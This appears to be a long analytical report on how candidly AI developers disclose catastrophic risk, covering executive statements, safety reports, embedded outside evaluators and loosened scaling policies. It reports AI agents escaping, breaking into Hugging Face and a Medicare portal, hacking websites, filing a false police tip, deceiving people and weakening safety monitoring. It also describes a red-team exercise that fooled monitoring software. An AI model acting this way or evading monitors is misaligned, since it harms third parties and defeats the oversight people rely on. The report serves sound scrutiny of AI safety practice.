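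The sharper warnings began with two papers in June. On June 4, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* set out evidence that AI was speeding up AI development. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The paper considers what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It raises the possibility that the occasional misbehaviour seen in today's models would compound from one generation to the next "until we lose control of them".

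Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way everyone could verify. This condition would be hard to meet because several laboratories in several countries would have to take part, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. According to Dawn, five other developers, including OpenAI and Google's parent company, did not immediately tell reporters whether they would join.

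On June 8, OpenAI followed with *Built for broad benefit*, in which Altman and Pachocki (2026) proposed an international organisation that could coordinate action to reduce catastrophic risk, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Most of the paper is about sharing the benefits of AI, which they compare to rural electrification. They use the words "catastrophic risk" once and don't describe how a catastrophe might happen. Anthropic had said much more about what it feared.

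*OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star, noted that OpenAI had been making this proposal since 2023, calling for an international authority that could limit how fast AI capabilities grow. On this point, Altman had returned to an earlier position after sounding hostile to government approval in 2025. Some critics dismissed both papers as publicity for the companies' share offerings.

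In July, OpenAI's models escaped and there was a break-in at Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", Semafor reported. He said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on September 6. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later.

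On September 12, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said that events since the summer had convinced him that spending more on safety would not be enough. He also warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

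According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the other leaders responded to the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, wrote an hour after it was published that "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and in an interview released that day he ruled out a share offering in 2026. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details needed work.

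Someone can endorse a slower pace without saying how large the risk is, and Berkowitz doubted whether the four meant the same thing by "slow". Amodei's forecast is more useful for judging his candour because it has a date, so if he was exaggerating, people will be able to hold it against him by September 2027. A chief executive who wanted to play down the danger would be unlikely to have written it two months before selling shares to the public.

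### The companies that say less

Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement, and all three companies have discussed the risk repeatedly since. Executives at larger technology companies, which have also invested heavily in AI, have mostly dismissed the danger or avoided discussing it.

| Company | Executive | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella | "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast" (2023) |
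| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" (2023) |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos | The idea of an AI overlord that kills everyone is "overhyped" (2018) |
| Apple | Tim Cook | Asked about extinction, he called for regulation and did not answer the question (2023) |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | "The biggest risk could be missing out" (2025) |

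The table simplifies some of these companies' positions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that it made sense to worry about biological weapons, while describing deception by AI models as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called concern about extinction "complete B.S.", but his successor, Shengjia Zhao, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July 2026. Around the same time, according to Semafor, Zuckerberg wrote in The Wall Street Journal that he was surprised to find the discussion "so filled with doom".

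The motive argument predicts this pattern. Nvidia and Microsoft would lose a great deal if governments restricted AI, and their leaders say little about reasons to restrict it. However, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind went into AI because they expected it to transform the world, for better or worse. Altman's 2015 essay expresses this expectation. A company founded by such people will talk about catastrophe more than a software company that took up AI later, even if both say what they believe. Zuckerberg and LeCun may simply believe that the danger is remote.

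A comparison within Google removes some of these differences. Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's own leaders do not, and the company's communications rarely mention such risks. Pichai answers to Google's shareholders more directly than Legg does, so the difference also fits the motive argument. But Pichai runs a company that sells advertising, phones and much else, and interviewers ask him about those too. Asked about the downsides of AI on the American television programme 60 Minutes in 2023, he said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

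Pichai made his remark about missing out in February 2025, at a government summit on AI in Paris. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" because governments had shown too little urgency. Both men faced the same political climate, so it can't explain why they differed.

Government restrictions, as well as profit, can keep companies quiet. The leaders of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had said nothing in public about extreme risks before late 2025, but the company was under instructions from Beijing not to speak to the media without approval. Peng Zhang, who runs Z.ai, a competing commercial developer in China, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The ban would apply to his own company.

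### Other reasons for a change of message

If a chief executive warns of extinction one year and describes a manageable transition two years later, the executive may be hiding a belief. But at least four other explanations each fit part of this record.

The executive may have seen new evidence. This explains the changes of 2026 quite well, because they followed particular events. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, admitted that it had not endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". New evidence is a weaker explanation for Altman's softer tone of 2023 to 2025, because his 2015 warning was about machines far more capable than people. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT without disaster, which could reasonably have reassured him about chatbots, but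 it is little evidence of how those machines would behave.

The audience also matters. Altman's two Senate appearances are less comparable than they look, because the senators in 2023 were examining how to regulate AI, while the 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race". A witness who answers the senators' questions will sound more worried at the first hearing than at the second.

Politics could have pushed Altman in either direction. In 2025 the Trump administration was largely resisting binding regulation, and his testimony fit that position. By September 2026, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

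But the administration was still hostile to a slowdown. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei had also been under pressure to sound less gloomy. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he had denied responsibility for the public's sense of doom about AI but accepted that the industry had a problem with trust.

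Finally, the change may be partly due to how the press quotes companies. AFP, reporting on the June papers, wrote that OpenAI predicted recursive self-improvement by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki had written only that by then AI systems working "in tandem" with staff might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research. This was a retreat from OpenAI's goal the previous autumn, which was to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by that date, as The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out.

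The Future of Life Institute's record has a similar limitation. The institute grouped quotations by company and judged how often each company's leaders discuss extreme risks, but it did not count how often risk comes up across everything they said. Because it campaigns on AI risk, it may be quicker to notice a leader going quiet than one speaking up. For a proper count, researchers would have to choose speeches, interviews and blog posts by a fixed rule, so that the most quotable sentences do not determine the result. They would also have to compare the same kinds of occasion from year to year and separate warnings of catastrophe from warnings about jobs or fake videos.

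Lobbying is a useful check on companies' public statements, because companies pay for it and usually expect fewer people to notice it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, complained in September 2026 that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat requirements for outside audits in states including Massachusetts. In a post dated September 9, Lehane listed the audits proposed in Massachusetts among the measures OpenAI had supported. Both could be right if OpenAI changed its position. If it was lobbying against the audits while praising them in public, that would be much stronger evidence of insincerity than a change of tone between two essays, though the insincerity would be about the remedy and not necessarily about the size of the risk.

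### Where private views are known

A change in what someone says publicly is good evidence of concealment only if their private view stayed the same. There is some evidence of what a few executives said in private.

Google's co-founder Larry Page is the clearest case. Several people have reported that he thinks AI could replace humanity and isn't troubled by the prospect. In private he reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". He has rarely spoken in public on any subject for years, so the difference is between his reported private opinion and his public silence. But these accounts are second-hand, and Page has not run Google's parent company, Alphabet, since 2019.

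In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Cade Metz's book Genius Makers, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. This is about as direct as evidence of a commercial or political motive gets, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg privately believed the warnings. He seems to have thought they were wrong as well as unhelpful, and he said much the same in public two years later.

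Altman's private statements from 2015 match his public ones. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded that almost certainly no one could. The email supports the view that he meant his early warnings. It doesn't show what he believed ten years later, when he wrote that the transition would be manageable. By then he may have been hiding his fears or may have talked himself out of them, and readers can't tell which from a published essay.

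Coxon claimed more recently that senior people sound calmer in public than in private, but no one can check this against a particular speech. Pachocki's September post complicates the claim, because he is one of the industry's most senior researchers and published his worry under his own name.

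## Safety reports and incident disclosures compared with outside checks

A system card contains many more claims that outsiders can test than a chief executive's essay does, because it records what testers asked a model to do and how often the model succeeded. Outside evaluators can repeat some of those tests, and since 2025 a few have also read internal evidence behind the published conclusions. The incidents of 2026 provide another check, because they show how long companies took to notice what their models had done and to tell the people affected.

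### From a test score to a release

No test shows directly that a model is safe, so the company infers this from the model's failure on certain tasks. For biological weapons, the company's safety framework sets a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help. Testers can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they write questions and exercises that stand in for parts of the work. They compare the model's score with a pass mark or with the scores of human experts. If the score is low enough, the company concludes that the model lacks the ability and releases it with ordinary safeguards. If the score is high, it has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability.

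This reasoning can go wrong if testers examine the wrong version of the model. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models and would gain from wider access, but a test just before release can't prevent an accident that happens inside the company months earlier.

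A test also measures only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model, a process called elicitation. A 2025 review of the companies' evaluation reports collected large discrepancies. On one set of hacking tests, a Meta model's performance rose from 5 percent to 100 percent when other researchers repeated the tests with better methods. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts matter because a real user can keep trying. A model that succeeds 15 percent of the time on each try will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

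The reviewer picked these examples by hand because companies publish too little about their methods for a systematic comparison. The Meta model also wasn't dangerous. But poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is, since testers can easily miss an ability the model has but rarely find one it lacks. A company with no commercial interest would make the same mistake. According to the motive argument, a company also has less reason to look again when the first answer is convenient.

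Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The full statement is informative, but someone who hears only that the models are below the threshold would not guess that they might have crossed the old one.

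The company then writes its own summary. OpenAI has acknowledged the risk in this, giving "additional protections against self-confirmation" as one reason it uses outside assessors.

### What critics found in the documents

The 2025 review's main criticism was that companies did not explain how they got from their scores to their conclusions. Its best example was OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that strong models would soon all score too high for it to distinguish between them. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so they had not crossed its threshold for high risk.

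The conclusion may have been right, because answering questions better than an expert is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work. But OpenAI did not explain this or say what score would have changed its conclusion. It warned readers that the danger was close, which was not reassuring, but gave them no way to check whether the model had already crossed the line. The reviewer had similar complaints about Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but accepted that DeepMind's low scores on hacking tests suggested its model was not dangerous in that respect.

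*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the policies that set the thresholds. It covers five safety frameworks, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the critique in a series that gives its contributors' own views.

None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after taking precautions, or planned to put numbers on its estimates. Collman and colleagues also object to small omissions in the wording. DeepMind describes its precautions for models that "pose risks of severe harm". Collman and colleagues would insert "we assess to" before "pose", because a model can be dangerous without anyone at the company knowing it. In another example, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it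 did not think the ability was well enough understood. That is hard to reconcile with the same policy's call for a compelling case that Anthropic isn't overlooking any substantial threat, though the critics knew about the gap only because Anthropic had pointed it out.

Collman and colleagues blame these gaps on companies' incentives. They expect an honest estimate of the total risk to put off investors and make policymakers question whether the companies should exist. The documents can't establish that motive, because a company that didn't know how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe would also leave it out. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful, and that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. But NASA can draw on decades of launches and tests of individual parts. A figure that a company had calculated and withheld would be much better evidence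 of motive.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI's history gives some support to the theory that deadlines lead to weak tests. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, whereas some testers of GPT-4 had had months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster and it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

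OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch. This partly answers the complaint, because early access lets testers start sooner, but it doesn't show how long they had with the final version.

Automation could reasonably explain some of the saving. A computer can run a thousand exam questions overnight, but people need longer to work out why a model gave a strange answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes rules that require staff to make an evidence-based argument for safety. A model must also pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These rules make it harder to skip a step, though reviewers can still rush.

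### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

System cards describe one model at a time. In 2026, Anthropic also began publishing periodic reports on the risk from all its models. The second report, dated August 14, contains some of the most damaging facts a developer has disclosed about its own safeguards.

Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review.

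Anthropic then used one of its models to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It also wrote that discovering the gap had made it think similar problems were more likely.

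The gap was already open when Anthropic published its first report in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk "very low", and the company now says it should have given the higher rating of "low". Concealment doesn't explain this error well, because the company says it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. People inside the company could have found the problem by checking, so the episode shows that a sincere safety report can still be wrong on an important point.

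Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but raised it to allow for uncertainty. A company trying to make the risk look small could easily have used those arguments to justify leaving the rating unchanged. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

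Unusually, the report includes a review by an Anthropic model, Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the section it assessed as candid and largely faithful, but criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected to Anthropic's decision to black out an entire incident that could have been described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail, but it published the report without doing so. The review is not an outside check, because the model is Anthropic's own, but Anthropic did publish criticism that it could have deleted.

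Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not. Mowshowitz (2026), an outside reader, called the report a "moderately positive update overall" in *Anthropic Risk Report*, assuming that Anthropic was not omitting the worst facts. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the report, and had not expected the company to disclose them all. But he found several of its arguments weak. Anthropic relied partly on the claim that it would notice if its models behaved badly, yet it had recently failed to notice that models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access.

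One sentence in the report allows a rare comparison between what a company published and what it wrote privately. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

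The public sentence matches Anthropic's best estimate but leaves out the company's uncertainty about it. The omission made the situation look slightly better understood than it was, which matters because faster AI research could bring more dangerous models sooner. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Researchers made the same kind of comparison with ExxonMobil's forecasts, but the gap here is far smaller. One sentence also can't show whether Anthropic's edits usually go in this direction.

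### Where METR agreed with Anthropic

METR has often accepted Anthropic's conclusions about risk while criticising its reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the text it had redacted from a pilot report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR agreed with the report's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

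In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of a section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey whose questions were too crude, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because it had since run its own tests on the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

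On this point, Anthropic had probably described the risk correctly but overstated how well it could support that description. That is less serious than understating the risk, but the habit could become dangerous, because a weak argument that is right about one model may be wrong about the next, and readers would have no warning. METR's reviews dealt with sabotage and automated research, so they would not have caught the missing biological filters.

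METR also tested some of the safeguards directly by having one of its researchers spend weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes (METR 2026). METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. This reasoning assumes that models write out their plans where a monitor can read them. By November, Mills's anonymous sources were saying that the most advanced unreleased models sometimes did not write out their plans this way.

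Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside these companies. METR said that none of the companies had removed information important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

### The evidence behind the black bars

METR's next major assessment of Anthropic was harder for outsiders to check. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main statistical analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, but other assumptions, many of which fitted the data about equally well, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase.

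METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which findings depended on evidence withheld from them. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

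Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the cuts. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, replied on December 4 that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and described it as a trade-off.

The commercial reason for withholding the pages is believable, since a rival would pay a great deal for a list of what had made Anthropic faster. The case also shows how profit can keep evidence from the public without making the risk look smaller. Among outsiders, only METR can tell whether the missing pages are more alarming than the published ones, and it was free to report its conclusions. Everyone else outside the company has to trust METR's judgement on a question where its own team did not fully agree.

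The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models while testing their hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the others involved Mythos 5. Some involved deceiving people outside the test. These findings show that the models could be dangerous in ways their developers did not intend. They would be evidence of understatement only if they conflicted with what the developers had published about the same models, and both developers had by then disclosed similar behaviour in their own tests.

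### Who may publish what

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Amodei and Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Until then, companies had mostly used outsiders to test particular models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team on October 15, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organisations.

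The main published terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and access | Six people, with employee-like access | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed topics | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected records |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including what Apollo could not assess | One report, covering released models only |
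| What the company may remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised the company's lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised its power to redact. A company without a veto can't suppress a conclusion, but it can redact so much of the evidence that readers have to take the conclusion on trust, as the November assessment showed.

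OpenAI's terms, set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, are tighter. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. The most capable models are often internal, so this restriction could hide the most important findings. However, Transluce must give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's parent foundation, and it can tell the public what access it asked for and did not get. It also wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

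Companies can delay findings as well as cut them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give software companies the same chance, since publishing a flaw too early can help attackers. That reason is weaker when the finding is a general judgement, such as that a company's tests are poor, because an attacker can do little with it.

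The evaluators' contact with staff may matter even more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether OpenAI would notice. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts the team and isn't on an approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may make the refusal public, according to Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

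A rule like this can prevent an evaluator from publishing gossip as fact. It also lets the company learn which employees are talking to the evaluator. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed a researcher who said he was fired for communicating with METR. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages.

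OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for it to reach a definite answer, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, a finding of "no evidence of subversion" would show very little, and OpenAI should not present it as proof that there was none.

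The Gujarat experiment suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the inspectors. OpenAI is giving Transluce computing power, equipment and a place to work but no money, which removes one source of bias. But OpenAI chose all four organisations and must approve the individual Transluce staff. Some of the four are also less independent than others. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz noted a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

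### What the incidents of 2026 showed

An accident can test a company's candour in a way that a planned evaluation can't, because the company doesn't choose the subject or the date. If the company takes a long time to notice the accident, that suggests poor monitoring. A long delay between noticing it and telling the people affected is better evidence that the company wanted to keep it quiet, although the company may also need time to work out what happened.

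For the three main cases, the public dates often give only an outer limit.

| | OpenAI: intrusion at Hugging Face | OpenAI: Australian Medicare data portal | Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | July 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Company found it | By the end of July | By September | Within about two months |
| Those affected learned of it | By the end of July | September | About two months after the event |
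| Made public by | OpenAI, in July | Apparently OpenAI | Anthropic, on October 9 |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion within the month but was slower to understand the problem. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, told Axios that the problem had apparently been more widespread and lasted longer than researchers first thought. METR has since published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, so the public does not depend entirely on OpenAI's account.

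The Medicare case looks worse for OpenAI. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one of the company's agents breached the portal in June and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates in the table don't show when OpenAI noticed the breach. If it noticed in June and waited about three months to tell the government, that would support a charge of concealment. But it may have noticed only in September and reported the breach promptly, in which case its monitoring had failed for three months.

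In the Philadelphia case, a small Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The site's staff marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their complaint doesn't separate slow detection from slow reporting, but Anthropic's other incidents suggest that slow detection was a large part of the problem. Mowshowitz reports that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one Anthropic evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old records.

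Late detection is less dishonest than late disclosure, but it can also make risks look smaller than they are. Until Anthropic searched its records, it could honestly have said it knew of no such incidents. A company that profits when risk looks low has little commercial reason to look for old failures. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell a company that found nothing from one that never looked.

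The gap in the biological filters shows another kind of delay. It closed in April 2026, and the public learned about it in August, when the next scheduled report came out. Also that April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had gained improper access to its models. The company contained the access to its most capable model within 90 minutes, but this incident too became public only in the August report. A customer deciding in May whether to trust Anthropic's safeguards would not have known about either problem, although waiting four months for a periodic report is not secrecy.

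The companies' best reply is that much of this is public because they published it. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. On October 20 it added two more recent cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. Its own search after OpenAI's disclosures shows that disclosure can lead another developer to check.

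Some of these disclosures are stronger evidence of candor than others. When an agent has broken into another company or a government website, the victim may find out and go public, so the developer has good reason to disclose it first. But outsiders were unlikely to discover that Anthropic's filters had been off for contractors. Anthropic disclosed this, and that its February rating had been wrong, three months before selling shares to the public. These admissions risked hurting the company, and a company determined to understate its risks would probably not have made them.

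Anthropic's disclosure makes it hard to compare companies by counting their incidents. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have had no such gap, found one and not disclosed it, or never checked. Anthropic looks worse than all of them in such a count because it checked and published what it found.

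## Promises loosened and pauses taken

A company that stops training a model loses time to its rivals, so a pause is harder to fake than an essay expressing worry. Like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, it is a signal of concern that requires a sacrifice. How much it reveals depends on what the company gives up and what it gets in return.

An outsider who overlooks the other benefits of a pause will think the company is more worried about an accident than it is. Suppose a pause costs a company $500 million and prevents an accident that would cost it $50 billion. If the company gains nothing else by pausing, it will pause only if it thinks the chance of the accident is above 1 percent. But a pause can also please regulators and keep worried researchers from resigning. If those benefits are worth $400 million, the net cost of pausing falls to $100 million, and the company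 will pause at any risk above 0.2 percent.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

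Anthropic loosened its promises on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them.

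The promise therefore holds when Anthropic is far ahead or everyone is careful, but it lapses if even one close rival is careless or secretive, which is when race pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

Under Version 3.0, a model is highly capable if it could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". If the definition had not changed by then, an estimate above two could have triggered these commitments and a duty to seek outside review of a heavily redacted risk report.

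Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call the risk low, but the results did not prove the risk was high. Anthropic said it had applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, but that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that future models would need. A company statement reported by Firstpost was more direct, citing "heightened competition". An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

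Anthropic also said it could have kept the old promise by defining future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Outsiders would have found such a loose definition much harder to notice. Some of Anthropic's smaller revisions attracted less attention. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed their security standard so they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft by a few employees. Three more versions of the policy had taken effect by May 26, 2026, according to Anthropic's list. Version 3.0 still used the phrase "significantly help" in its threshold for novel biological weapons, so the company must have adopted the more demanding "functionally substitute" test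 after February.

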